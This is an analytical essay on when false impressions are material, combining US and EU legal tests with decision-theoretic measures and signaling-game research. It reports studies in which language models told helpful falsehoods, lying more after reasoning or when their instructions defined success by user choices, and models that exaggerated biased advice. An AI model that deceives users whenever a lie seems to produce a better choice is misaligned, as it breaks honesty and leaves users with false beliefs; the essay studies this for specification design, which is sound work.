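# Materiality of false impressions as expected change in a user's choice

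## Materiality in law and the model of a user's decision

In law, a false statement or misleading omission usually counts as deception only if it is material, which roughly means that it is likely to affect the recipient's decision. If a seller misstates the color of a shipping carton, few buyers would act differently if they knew the true color. Misstating the age of the product is more likely to change what buyers decide.

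Courts and regulators apply this requirement by judgment, case by case. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a more exact way to state it. An analyst writes down what a person can do, what they believe and what they value, then calculates how a false belief affects their choice. This is useful for AI assistants, which many people now turn to for advice. A developer who wants to forbid deception in a system's specification (the document that sets out how the system should behave) must decide which falsehoods the ban covers. Banning all of them would rule out rounded numbers and simplified explanations, but banning only the material ones requires a test that the system or its auditors can apply.

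A *false impression* is a belief, caused by a message or an omission, that departs from what the speaker's evidence supports. An adviser who reads out only the favorable half of a file creates one, even if every sentence is true. The *warranted belief* is the probability that the speaker's evidence supports, which an honest and complete message would give the user. Both definitions depend on the speaker's evidence rather than the actual facts, so an adviser who honestly reports good evidence that happens to support a wrong conclusion creates no false impression.

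### The legal tests

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983), which polices advertising in the United States, listed three elements of deception in its *Policy Statement on Deception*. The seller must state, omit or do something likely to mislead; the consumer must be acting reasonably; and the statement, omission or practice must be material, meaning "likely to affect a consumer's choice of or conduct regarding a product". Conduct includes what owners do long after the sale, as in the agency's example of a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that a business is unlikely to promote something it thinks consumers ignore. It also presumes materiality for claims that significantly involve health or safety, or that concern a product's central characteristics. For other claims, it may ask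 for evidence, such as a reliable survey or a higher price for products with the advertised feature. The FTC (2016) repeated the test in an enforcement policy statement.

The best-known American test comes from a securities case that the US Supreme Court decided in 1976, *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* National Industries, which owned 34% of TSC, proposed to exchange its own securities for all of TSC's assets, and the two firms sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. The statement cited an investment bank's favorable opinion, which mentioned a substantial premium over the market price. But the statement left out a later letter in which the bank valued one of the offered securities, a warrant, at about $3.50, when its market price was $5.25. The appeals court calculated that the lower figure cut the premium on TSC's common stock from 22% to 2%.

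The appeals court had found this omission and others material because a reasonable shareholder "might" consider such facts important. The Supreme Court thought that word too weak. It held that an omitted fact is material when there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would find it important when choosing how to vote. It sent the case back, since none of the omissions was so obviously important that a judge could settle the question without a trial.

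The Court rejected a lower standard because managers who faced liability for every small omission would protect themselves with "an avalanche of trivial information", and shareholders would make worse choices. It also decided against a stricter test. Ideally, the Court wrote, a judge would find out whether shareholders would have approved the deal had the statement been accurate, but nobody can determine that with certainty afterward. Because management controls what goes into the statement, the Court resolved such doubts in the shareholders' favor.

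Twelve years later, in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court extended the test to ordinary trading in shares. Basic had publicly denied three times that it knew of any merger talks or other news behind the trading in its stock. Its board then endorsed an offer of $46 a share, and shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The appeals court had reasoned that the denials made the talks material because the talks made the denials untrue. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because a false statement about an insignificant fact is still immaterial. For an event that may or may not happen, it endorsed balancing the "indicated probability" of the event against its "anticipated magnitude" for the company. A buyout is the biggest event that can happen to a small company, so talks about one can become material early, at a stage when most such talks still fail.

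The European Union's AI Act contains a narrower test. Article 5(1)(a), as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive, techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The distortion must lead to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause someone "significant harm". *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, dates the ban to 2 February 2025. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, left this test unchanged but added bans to Article 5 on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material.

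### A different decision, or weight in the deliberation

These texts mix two ideas of when a falsehood matters. Under the first, a false impression is material if the person would have decided differently without it. The AI Act uses a test of this form. The US Supreme Court quoted an older one in *TSC*, under which a misstatement was material if the shareholder would have taken "a contrary course" without it.

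On the other reading, a false impression is material if the fact it hides would have mattered in the person's thinking, whatever they decided. The Court adopted this reading in *TSC*. It required a substantial likelihood that the fact would have had "actual significance in the deliberations", and expressly did not require proof that disclosure would probably have changed the vote. A TSC shareholder who learns that the premium is 2% and not 22% might reread the terms and still vote for the deal because it promised more dividend income. The omitted fact mattered to that shareholder even though it did not change their vote.

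The FTC treated the two ideas as one. It defined a material claim as one likely to affect choice, and added that such information is, in other words, "important to consumers". It then found injury wherever consumers would have chosen differently, and concluded that "injury and materiality are different names for the same concept". That conclusion holds only if a material claim is one that changes the consumer's choice, because a buyer who gives real weight to a false claim but would have bought the product anyway has suffered no injury in the FTC's sense.

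The difference between affecting a person's deliberation and changing their choice matters little when the audience is a whole market. If shoppers in general care about a feature, some of them will be nearly indifferent between two products, and a false claim about the feature will change what those few choose. When one user talks with one assistant, a false claim can affect the user's deliberation without changing the choice, so a specification has to make clear which of the two counts as material.

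The first reading is also not just a stricter version of the second. Someone torn between two nearly identical products may choose by the color of the carton, though hardly anyone would call that fact important. The AI Act's harm condition would exclude such a case. It also considers how much harm the changed decision does, which decision theorists measure as an expected loss. That harm may fall on a third party, which a model of the user's own interests leaves out.

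All the American tests also attach a probability to the effect, in the words "likely" or "substantial likelihood". In *TSC* the US Supreme Court equated how significant a fact must be with how certain it must be that the fact would affect a reasonable investor's judgment. A mathematical version has to separate the two, since a fact can be almost certain to have a tiny effect, or have a small chance of a very large one.

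Whether materiality should be expressed mathematically is disputed. In *Basic*, the US Supreme Court quoted an advisory committee on corporate disclosure, which had concluded that materiality is a matter of judgment and that it is "not possible to translate this into a numerical formula". The Court said that courts would do well to heed this advice. It rejected a rule that merger talks become material only when the companies agree on price and structure. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the law firm Proskauer reports, the Court also rejected a rule that reports of a drug's side effects are material only if they are statistically significant. The Bundesnetzagentur likewise describes Article 5 of the AI Act as requiring case-by-case assessment.

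Part of this objection does not apply to a decision model. In both cases the Court refused to let a single fact settle every dispute, and a decision model does not do that, because its inputs change with the user and the situation. The committee's own point is harder to answer, because someone still has to supply the inputs, and a number computed from guesses is no more reliable than the guesses.

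### States, beliefs, options and utilities

A decision problem starts with a set of *states*, the possible ways the world might be that affect the outcome and that the user cannot yet tell apart. The user's *belief* assigns each state *s* a probability *p(s)*, and the probabilities add up to 1. The *option set* contains the actions available to the user, including later actions and gathering more information. A *utility function* assigns each pair of action *a* and state *s* a number *u(a, s)* that measures how good the result is for the user.

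The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities over the states, each weighted by its probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ *p(s)* × *u(a, s)*, summed over all states *s*.

The *optimal action* is the one with the highest expected utility under a given belief. A misleading message changes only the user's belief *p*, not the world or the user's values, but that can be enough to change which action is optimal.

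Several pieces of legal doctrine correspond to parts of this model. The balance of probability and magnitude in *Basic* corresponds to the terms of the sum, where a 10% chance of gaining 50 adds as much as a 50% chance of gaining 10. (The opinion mentions only balancing; multiplying comes from decision theory.) In *TSC* the US Supreme Court also asked whether a fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information, which in the model is the information the user's belief is already based on. The joint statement to TSC's shareholders did not mention that two National executives chaired TSC's board and its executive committee. But it did disclose that National owned 34% of TSC and that its nominees held five of the ten board seats. A reader who knew this already knew most of what they could have inferred about National's influence from the two titles, and the Court declined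 to call the omission material as a matter of law.

The utilities in the model are the user's own. Similarly, the FTC takes consumers' preferences as given, whether or not they are objectively justified. It also cites the American Law Institute's *Restatement* of tort law, a widely used summary of legal rules, which states that ordinary people regard many "more-or-less sentimental considerations" as important, and that a fact can be material because the speaker knows that this particular listener cares about it, even if most people would not. When the speaker does not know what the listener cares about, the law uses the values of a "reasonable person" instead.

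The optimal action captures only the first of the two readings, whether a fact changes the user's choice. A fact can carry weight in the decision by changing the expected utility of every option, yet leave the same option best.

### The refurbished laptop

A user asks an AI assistant whether to buy a particular refurbished laptop, whose battery is either good or worn. Buying is worth +100 to the user if the battery is good and −100 if it is worn. Not buying is worth 0 either way.

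Let *p* be the probability that the battery is good. The expected utility of buying is then

100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 100,

which is above zero, the value of skipping, exactly when *p* is above 50%. At 50% the two actions tie.

Before hearing from the assistant, the user puts the chance of a good battery at 60%. The assistant's evidence supports 30%, which is the warranted belief. Suppose the assistant sends one of two misleading messages instead of sharing all its evidence. Message A leaves the user at 45% and message B at 55%. Both are above 30%, so both messages leave a false impression. Users act on the beliefs they hold, so each row below gives the expected utility of buying, calculated from the belief in that row.

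| The user's situation | Probability of a good battery | Expected utility of buying | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, before any message | 60% | +20 | Buy |
| Warranted belief, after an honest and complete message | 30% | −40 | Skip |
| After misleading message A | 45% | −10 | Skip |
| After misleading message B | 55% | +10 | Buy |

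## Three measures of effect: a changed choice, a shifted probability and a lost payoff

Message A leaves the laptop buyer's belief 15 percentage points above the warranted 30%, and message B leaves it 25 points above. Those distances measure how wrong the buyer is about the battery, but not whether the error matters to the purchase. To find that out, an analyst compares what the buyer does under the false impression with what they would do in a comparison case, which here is receiving the honest and complete message.

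### A changed choice

The warranted belief is *w*, and the misleading message produces the belief *b*. The optimal actions under these beliefs are *a(w)* and *a(b)*. A *choice change* occurs when *a(b)* differs from *a(w)*, so this measure is binary.

Message A does not change the choice, since the user skips the laptop at 45% just as they would at 30%. Message B does, because it moves the user's belief across the 50% threshold. An error that moves the belief from 30% to 49% therefore has no effect on this measure, while one that moves it from 49% to 51% has the full effect.

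### A shifted probability

A speaker has to know the user's utilities to apply that test, and an assistant seldom does. Suppose it could be talking to any of three people, all of whom gain 100 from a good battery. With a worn battery, a desk worker loses 60, the user in the original example loses 100 and a frequent traveler loses 160. The assistant gives them probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The desk worker buys if the chance of a good battery is above 37.5%, the original user above 50% and the traveler above about 61.5%.

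The probability of an action is the total probability of the users for whom that action is optimal. After the honest message, nobody buys. After message A, the desk worker buys, so the probability of a purchase rises from 0 to 25%. After message B, the original user buys too, and the probability rises to 75%. These rises are the *probability shifts* for buying. Message A had no effect on the user in the original example, but it has a considerable effect when the assistant does not know who is asking.

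If there are many actions, an analyst can add up the absolute changes in their probabilities and halve the total to get the total variation distance. Switches in opposite directions can cancel out in this measure. Suppose one laptop is lighter, another has a bigger screen, and an assistant swaps their descriptions. If half of its users want a light laptop and half want a big screen, every user picks the wrong one, but each laptop still has a 50% chance of being chosen. The probability that a user's choice changes is therefore a separate measure, and it is never smaller than the total variation distance. The two are equal in the battery example because everyone who switches moves toward buying.

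### A lost payoff

*Expected loss* is the expected utility that the user gives up by acting on the false impression:

Loss = EU*w*(*a(w)*) − EU*w*(*a(b)*),

where EU*w* is expected utility calculated with the warranted belief. Message A costs the original user nothing, since they skip either way. Message B leads them to buy, which is worth −40 at the warranted belief, when they could have skipped for 0. Their expected loss is 40. The user thinks the purchase is worth +10, but that figure comes from the false belief and plays no part in the calculation.

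A similar measure appears in *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a study of how agents can protect themselves from deceivers who reason about them. It compares the victim's expected reward when acting on false beliefs with the reward the victim could expect if it could see through the bluff.

When the assistant is unsure which of the three possible users it has, it can average the loss over them. The desk worker loses 12 by buying, because 30% of 100 minus 70% of 60 is −12. Message A therefore has an average loss of 25% × 12 = 3, and message B has an average loss of 3 + 50% × 40 = 23.

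| Effect, compared with the honest message | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in belief | 15 points | 25 points |
| Choice change, original user | No | Yes |
| Expected loss, original user | 0 | 40 |
| Shift in the probability of buying, three possible users | 25 points | 75 points |
| Average expected loss, three possible users | 3 | 23 |

The error in belief also limits the loss. For the original user, each extra point of probability makes buying look better by 2. They buy only if buying looks at least as good as skipping, so if their belief is *d* points too high, the purchase can be worth at most 2*d* less than skipping. The limit is 30 for message A and 50 for message B. A small error therefore causes at most a small loss, unless a great deal depends on the belief.

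### Where the measures give different answers

At a warranted belief of exactly 50%, buying and skipping are equally good, so there is no single optimal action. If a message then moves the user to 51%, they buy. The expected loss is zero, but whether the user's choice changed depends on what the analyst assumed they would do at the tie. The same problem arises in persuasion theory. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) considers a sender who profits only from an action that the receiver takes at a belief of exactly one half, purely because of how the receiver breaks ties. It excludes actions that are never the single best choice at any belief, because otherwise no method could guarantee the sender good results. For materiality, a simpler fix is to count a choice change only if the user's action is not among the best ones under the warranted belief. A choice change then occurs exactly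 when the expected loss is above zero.

The repair does not help with near-ties. If the warranted belief is 49% and the message leaves the user at 51%, the choice changes but the loss is only 2. A yes-or-no test gives this message the same result as message B, which causes a loss of 40.

A false claim can also change very few choices but cause a very large loss when it does. Suppose an assistant tells users that a snack contains no nuts, despite having evidence that it does. One user in a thousand has a severe allergy and would lose 50,000 by eating it, on the utility scale of the laptop example, while everyone else would eat it regardless. The claim changes the choice of 0.1% of users, compared with 75% for message B, but its average loss is 50, more than double message B's 23. A developer who set a threshold on the probability of a changed choice would let the more harmful falsehood through.

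A false impression can also turn out well. If the battery is good, the user who bought because of message B gains 100. The expected loss is still 40, because the speaker's evidence gave that outcome only a 30% chance. Expected loss can never be negative when the comparison case is the honest and complete message, since *a(w)* is by definition the best action under the warranted belief. A false impression can improve the expected result only if the user would otherwise have done something worse than *a(w)*. This is true of message A if the alternative is silence, because the original user would have bought the laptop at their prior belief of 60%. Message A gets them to skip it, which improves the expected result by 40, but still leaves them too optimistic about the battery.

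### Which measure the law describes

The AI Act tests whether a person makes a different decision than they otherwise would have, which is a changed choice. The FTC's "likely" comes closest to the probability of a changed choice. Expected loss corresponds to the FTC's idea of injury and, when the harm falls on the user, to the AI Act's harm condition.

None of the three measures captures how much a false impression weighs in a user's deliberation, which counts under *TSC*. Message A raises the apparent value of buying from −40 to −10. A careful buyer might well consider that change, but the original user still skips the laptop. To detect such an effect, an analyst would have to look at beliefs or the expected utility of each option.

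The phrase "expected change in choice" refers to the probability measure. A choice either changes (1) or does not (0), so the expected change is the probability that the choice changes, which is 25% for message A and 75% for message B when the assistant is unsure of the user. A specification that used this phrase would account for the assistant's uncertainty but ignore how much the user loses from each changed choice. To include that loss, it would need to use "expected loss" instead.

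### Pragmatic information

Information theory offers another way to measure a message's effect on what someone does. In the standard theory, the amount of information in a message depends on how improbable the message was, whatever the recipient does with it. In 2002 Weinberger, in *A Theory of Pragmatic Information and Its Application to the Quasi-species Model*, proposed a measure that depends on the recipient's decision instead. If *q(a)* is the probability of action *a* before the message and *p(a)* its probability afterward, the *pragmatic information* of the message is

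Σ *p(a)* × log₂(*p(a)* / *q(a)*), summed over all actions *a*.

The result is in bits, and it is zero if the message changes none of the probabilities. For a source that could send many messages, Weinberger averages the result over all of them.

Of the three possible laptop users, the desk worker and the original user would buy at the prior belief of 60%, so the probability of a purchase is 75% before any message. The honest message cuts it to zero and carries 2 bits of pragmatic information. Message A cuts it to 25% and carries about 0.8 bits. Message B leaves it at 75% and carries none, although it does the most damage compared with the truth. Pragmatic information measures the change from what the user would have done before the message arrived, so a falsehood that keeps the user from changing a bad choice scores zero.

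Using the honest message as the starting point does not fix this, because the formula requires every action to have a starting probability above zero, and after the honest message the probability of buying is zero. The formula also cannot be applied to any user who is certain to choose one option, which includes every user in the basic decision model.

In *Towards a Theory of Pragmatic Information*, Weinberger (2024) later replaced the probabilities of actions with the decision-maker's beliefs about whatever the decision depends on, which for the laptop is the state of the battery. The honest message then carries about 0.27 bits, message A about 0.07 and message B about 0.007. Message B's value is no longer zero because it moves the user's belief from 60% to 55%, though it changes nobody's action. This version is closer than the earlier one to measuring a message's weight in deliberation,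 but further from testing whether the message changes a choice.

Weinberger deliberately separates pragmatic information, which is measured in bits, from the value of a message, which would be measured in dollars or something else the decision-maker can use. A message that misinforms can carry as many bits as one that helps, because the formula measures how far the probabilities moved, not whether they moved in a good direction. There may also be no agreed way to assign the values. Weinberger asks how to compare a message that will probably do good but might cause a disaster with one that reliably leads to mildly bad results, and doubts that people's rankings of messages would be consistent. He settles for sorting messages into useful, irrelevant and disinformative ones, according to whether the recipient is better off, no different or worse off than without them.

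Under that sorting, message A is useful to the original laptop user and message B is irrelevant, again because each message is compared with silence. The doubts about value also apply to expected loss, since it presupposes a utility function that already determines how the user weighs a small chance of disaster.

### False statements that lead to good actions

Research on conversation has studied helpful falsehoods directly. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) models three kinds of speaker. A belief-oriented speaker tries to make the listener's beliefs accurate. An action-oriented speaker tries to get the listener to take the best available action. A combined speaker chooses the message that gives the listener the highest expected reward, averaged over the actions the listener might take in response.

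To tell these speakers apart, they designed a game called *signaling bandits*. (A "bandit" problem, named after the slot machine, involves choosing between options with unknown payoffs.) In the version that later experiments used, a tour guide advises a tourist who must pick one of three mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its color and pattern. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth +1, solid 0 and striped −1. Only the guide knows these values. The guide may send one message about one feature, such as "Green is +2".

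Suppose the mushrooms on offer are green striped (+1), green solid (+2) and blue spotted (−1). The tourist treats any feature the guide does not mention as worth 0 and picks at random between mushrooms that look equally good. If the guide truthfully says that green is worth +2, the tourist picks one of the two green mushrooms and gets 1.5 on average. No other true message does better. But if the guide falsely says that solid is worth +1, the tourist picks the green solid mushroom and gets 2.

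The lie works better than the truth only because the guide is allowed to mention just one feature. Someone who knew all six values would pick the same mushroom without being deceived. The lie can also do harm later, because a tourist who still believes it will prefer a red solid mushroom, worth 0, to a red spotted one, worth 1.

Sumers and colleagues simulated the three speakers in all 84 possible sets of three options, using colored shapes in place of mushrooms. The simulated listener usually chose the option that looked best.

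| Speaker | True messages | Average reward in the current choice | Average reward if the listener reuses the belief in any set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-oriented | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Action-oriented | 33% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Combined | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The speakers who cared about the listener's reward more than doubled it in the choice at hand, and lied about two-thirds of the time. Their advantage disappeared when the listener used the resulting belief in other choices. In another simulation, where the speakers had to plan for all nine options at once, the combined speaker's share of true messages rose to 53%, and the listener's average reward across sets rose to 0.95. A combined speaker that always sent the best message it could find was truthful only 49% of the time in the three-option sets, but when it planned for all nine options it sent only true messages, and the reward reached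 1.28.

These results matter for materiality tests based on effects on choice, because a false statement can look harmless or even kind if the option set contains only the decision in front of the user. Including later decisions that depend on the same belief makes honesty more valuable. But the action-oriented speaker lied in more than half of its messages even when it planned for all nine options, so the simulations do not show that honesty is always best.

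### Tests on people and language models

People playing the guide care about both truth and helpfulness. In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments with the mushroom game. In the first, participants chose freely among 30 messages, each pairing one of six features with one of five values. In the second, they saw a single message and used a slider to show whether they would say it or stay silent. Many of those messages were true but unhelpful, or false but helpful.

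The researchers fitted a weight, λ, to the answers. At λ = 0 a speaker cares only about saying true things, and at λ = 1 only about the listener's reward. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, the documentation for a formal version of the model, lists the fitted values. With neutral instructions, λ was 0.55 in the first experiment and 0.75 in the second. Instructions that stressed truth lowered it to 0.35 and 0.15, and instructions that stressed relevance raised it to 0.85 and 0.90. People became gradually more willing to say something false as it became more useful. The exact weights have limited meaning because they depend on the model's scoring scale, which gives a true statement +1 and a false one −1 however large the error is.

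Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, gave the same tasks to seven language models, all since superseded. When the models could choose any of the 30 messages, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo almost always told the truth and were helpful in about 90% of cases. Some others lied more when the researchers asked them to reason before answering. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct's share of true messages fell from 91% to 57%, while its share of helpful ones rose from 72% to 83%. Liu and colleagues read the Llama and Mixtral models' reasoning and found that it focused on getting the tourist to a good mushroom.

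In the say-it-or-stay-silent task, GPT-4 Turbo was much stricter about truth than people were. When it reasoned first, its λ was 0.06 under neutral instructions, against 0.75 for the human participants. Telling it that its job was to get tourists tasty mushrooms, and that it was allowed to lie, raised its λ to 0.75. The share of true statements among those it chose to say fell from 94% to 44%. How readily a system tells useful falsehoods may depend heavily on whether its instructions define success by the user's choices.

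In later studies with other tasks, the effect of instructions varied. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) used a politeness experiment in which speakers give feedback on something like a bad cake and can try to be informative, kind or both. Asking for one of these goals shifted the language models' responses in the same direction as people's, but further. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and Amiri-Margavi (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested models as advisers whose interests differed from the user's. Telling them to maximize their own payoff or to be honest made almost no difference. Their advice conveyed nearly all the information they had, but exaggerated by an amount that was constant for a given bias and larger when the bias was larger. A user who knew that amount could subtract it and choose as well as if the advice had been accurate.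 If the user took the advice at face value, the exaggeration would change only decisions close enough to a threshold.

Other researchers measure deception by its effect on beliefs alone. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, had language models talk to each other in four settings, such as a seller persuading a buyer to view a house. Their formal model includes a listener who takes the action with the highest expected reward, but their preferred measure, *belief misalignment*, is the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth. It matched human judgments of deception better than the existing measures they tried. One of those, "deceptive regret", despite its name, measures how far the listener's beliefs move, so a correction scores as high as a lie that moves them equally far.

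The existing measures that Abdulhai and colleagues describe score either statements or changes in belief, so the comparison does not show whether a measure of changed choices or lost payoffs would have matched human judgments even better. It suggests that people call a speaker deceptive largely because of what the listener ends up believing. By that standard, message A is deceptive even when it does not reduce the user's payoff.

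## The comparison case: silence, the truth or the best available message

The expected losses of 0 for message A and 40 for message B come from comparing the laptop buyer's action with the one they would take after an honest and complete message. A speaker accused of deception might prefer silence as the comparison. If the assistant had stayed silent, the buyer would have kept their prior belief of 60% and bought the laptop. Message B lowers that belief to 55%, and they still buy. Compared with silence, message B does no harm and moves the buyer's belief 5 points closer to the warranted 30%.

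| What the assistant sends | User's belief | Action | Choice change, compared with silence | Loss, compared with silence | Choice change, compared with the honest message | Loss, compared with the honest message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | Buy | No | 0 | Yes | 40 |
| Message A | 45% | Skip | Yes | −40 | No | 0 |
| Message B | 55% | Buy | No | 0 | Yes | 40 |
| Honest and complete message | 30% | Skip | Yes | −40 | No | 0 |

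A negative loss is a gain. The two comparisons disagree in every row about whether the choice changed. The two losses also differ by 40 in every row, which is what silence costs this user:

Loss compared with the honest message = loss compared with silence + loss from silence.

The last term is the same for every message, so both comparisons rank the messages in the same order. But their zero points differ, so message B is harmful under only one of them.

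Some users are not harmed by silence. The frequent traveler buys the laptop only if their belief is above about 61.5%, so at their prior belief of 60% they would skip it. A message that led them to buy it would be equally harmful on either comparison. The original user would make a mistake without any message, and with only two options, no message can leave them worse off than silence does. A test that compares messages with silence therefore protects only users who would have chosen well anyway.

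### Silence as a legal defense

Vivendi, a French media company, relied on the comparison with silence in a securities fraud case that the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided in 2016. The dispute concerned inflation in Vivendi's share price, meaning the part of the price that rested on investors' false beliefs. The shareholders' expert had not identified any new inflation for most of the misstatements, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Paul Weiss Discusses "Price Maintenance" Ruling in Securities Fraud Case* (2016). Vivendi argued that statements that merely maintain inflation do not affect the price. It said that it had a right to stay silent and that the inflation would have persisted if it had done so, according to Troutman's *Second Circuit Relaxes Burden for Proving Price Impact, Loss Causation*.

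The court disagreed, ruling that once a company chooses to speak, the question is "what would have happened if it had spoken truthfully" (quoted by Mondaq). A company may have no duty to raise a subject, but if it does, it must tell the whole truth. Message B resembles the statements Vivendi defended because it doesn't change a mistaken buyer's decision. An assistant that answers a question about the battery has chosen to speak, so by the court's reasoning its answer should be compared with a truthful one.

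The court also noted that silence might not have preserved the inflation. CLS Blue Sky Blog gives two examples from the ruling, that the truth may come out on its own and that concerns may grow while a company stays silent. Silence in conversation can also move a user's belief away from their prior. A user who asks about the battery and hears only about the screen may conclude that the battery is bad.

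### Lying, deception and damage

In *Lying and Deception in Games*, the economist Sobel (2020) models a sender who knows the true state and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. Sobel defines lying, deception and damage separately. The definitions of deception and damage compare the message sent with the other messages the sender could have sent.

*Lying* depends only on the accepted meaning of the words, not on the receiver's reaction. If a message means that the state is in a certain set, it is a lie when the true state is outside the set, true when the true state is inside it, and the whole truth when the set contains only the true state. Sellers who inflate their claims are therefore lying even if they deceive nobody because every buyer fully discounts the claims.

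*Deception* depends on beliefs. Message *m* is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message *n* such that

belief after *m* = *p* × (belief after *n*) + (1 − *p*) × *ρ*.

Here *p* is at least 0 and less than 1, *ρ* is a belief that assigns the true state zero probability, and the belief after *n* assigns it a positive probability. The belief after *m* is therefore the belief that *n* would have produced, mixed with some error. Suppose the assistant knows that the battery is worn. The user would assign this a 55% probability after message A and a 45% probability after message B. The belief after B equals 9/11 of the belief after A plus 2/11 of a certainty that the battery is good. Message B is therefore deceptive if message A was available.

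With more than two states, making the truth less probable is not enough. A deceptive message must lower the odds of the true state against at least one other state and raise them against none. Suppose the battery could also be dead, and one message leaves the user at 20% good, 60% worn and 20% dead, while another leaves them at 50%, 40% and 10%. If the battery is in fact worn, the second message makes the truth less probable. But it raises the odds of "worn" against "dead" from 3:1 to 4:1, so it is not deceptive compared with the first. This complication disappears if the sender can reveal the whole truth and be believed, because any belief short of certainty in the truth then meets the definition. (Sobel also defines a stronger form of deception, and relates each form to damage for a different family of receivers' preferences.)

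A message is *damaging* if, in the true state, the receiver's response to it gives them a lower payoff than their response to some other available message would have. Equivalently, the receiver's loss is above zero when measured against the best available message.

The laptop assistant does not know the state of the battery, only that its evidence supports 30%. To handle such cases, Sobel suggests treating the sender's probability as the state. A weather forecaster who reports a 5% chance of rain when their information supports 95% would then be lying. Sobel leans toward that verdict but is unsure, partly because it may be hard to document what the forecaster knew.

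### Objections to using the prior

Sobel considers using the receiver's prior belief as the comparison and finds two problems. First, a receiver might hold the same inaccurate belief whatever the sender says. If that belief is worse than the prior, every message counts as deceptive, though none has any influence. Second, the sender sometimes cannot avoid deceiving. A user who takes everything an assistant says as a sales pitch might end up further from the truth than they began, however honest the answer. Under Sobel's own definition, a sender with a finite set of messages always has at least one that is not deceptive.

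The two comparisons also give different results for half-truths. If a sender could have disclosed everything but makes only a partial disclosure that improves on the prior, the message is deceptive by Sobel's standard but not by the prior's. Message B is such a half-truth. Sobel would call a message "persuasive" if it gets the receiver to act differently than they would have on the prior alone, so message A is persuasive and message B is not.

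Silence can be one of the available messages, and it is deceptive if the sender could have brought the receiver closer to the truth. This demanding standard makes an assistant deceptive whenever it leaves out a fact that the user would have believed. The philosophers Fallis and Lewis reject it as too broad, writing in a passage quoted in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* that failing to reveal the whole truth does not always count as deception.

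*Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (Fallis and Lewis, 2019) criticizes an influential definition of deception by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, which uses two comparison cases. Skyrms calls a signal misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state, or raises that of a false one, compared with the prior. But to decide whether the sender gains and the receiver loses, he compares the outcome with what would happen if the receiver knew the truth.

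One of their examples involves a male animal that meets a female of unknown type: terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, each with probability 1/3. An amphibious female sends a signal that in effect means "I am either terrestrial or amphibious". This raises the probabilities of both "amphibious", which is true, and "terrestrial", which is false, to 1/2. The male then takes her to the beach, which is worth 8 to him and 10 to her. Had he known her type, he would have chosen the water, which is worth 10 to him and 2 to her. Under Skyrms's definition, the signal is deceptive even though its content is true. Fallis and Lewis argue that the definition is too broad. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, similarly finds that it can classify perfectly cooperative signaling as deceptive.

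### A liar worth listening to

In Sobel's model, deception is possible even when the receiver knows exactly how often the sender lies. In the laptop example, suppose the seller knows the state of the battery, always says "good" when it is good, and also says "good" half the time when it is worn. A buyer who knows this and starts out 60% confident that the battery is good becomes 75% confident on hearing "good", and buys the laptop. On hearing "worn", the buyer doesn't buy it.

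The buyer's average payoff is 40. If they ignored the seller, they would always buy and average 20, while with an honest seller they would average 60. The dishonest seller therefore leaves the buyer 20 better off than silence would and 20 worse off than honesty would. Each false "good" leaves the buyer with the same payoff as silence would, since they would have bought anyway, but with 100 less than the truth would. Sobel likewise observes that receivers can benefit when damaging messages are possible, if the alternative is communication that carries no information.

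### Damage and the FTC's materiality condition

Sobel notes that his definition of deception can accommodate two of the FTC's conditions, a misleading practice and a reasonable consumer, but leaves out the third, materiality. His definition of damage captures all three. He thinks it makes sense for the FTC to include damage because its guidelines exist to protect consumers and promote efficient outcomes.

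Sobel also describes a case of deception that changes nobody's behavior. A receiver has to guess a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and loses the square of the error. The sender knows the number but always sends the same message, so the receiver learns nothing and guesses 0.5. Any other message would convince the receiver that the number is exactly 0.5. When the number is 0.5, the usual message is deceptive, because another message would have revealed the truth. But it does no damage, because the receiver would guess 0.5 either way.

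Message A is likewise deceptive without being damaging to the original user, so a materiality condition based on damage would permit it.

### When the whole truth does not fit

A speaker often has no room for the whole truth. The mushroom guide described by Sumers and colleagues could mention only one feature, so the best true message earned the tourist 1.5, while the whole truth would have earned 2. If we compare the guide's message with the whole truth, we blame an honest guide for a loss of 0.5 that no true message available to the guide could have prevented.

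Sobel's comparison with the best available message has a different problem, because that message may be false. The guide's helpful lie earned the tourist the full 2, so by Sobel's definition the honest message is damaging and the lie is not. A specification could avoid this by comparing each message with the best true message that fits. The honest message's loss would then be zero, but the lie's would be −0.5, which still counts as a gain for the tourist. To forbid the lie, the specification would also need a rule about truth or belief.

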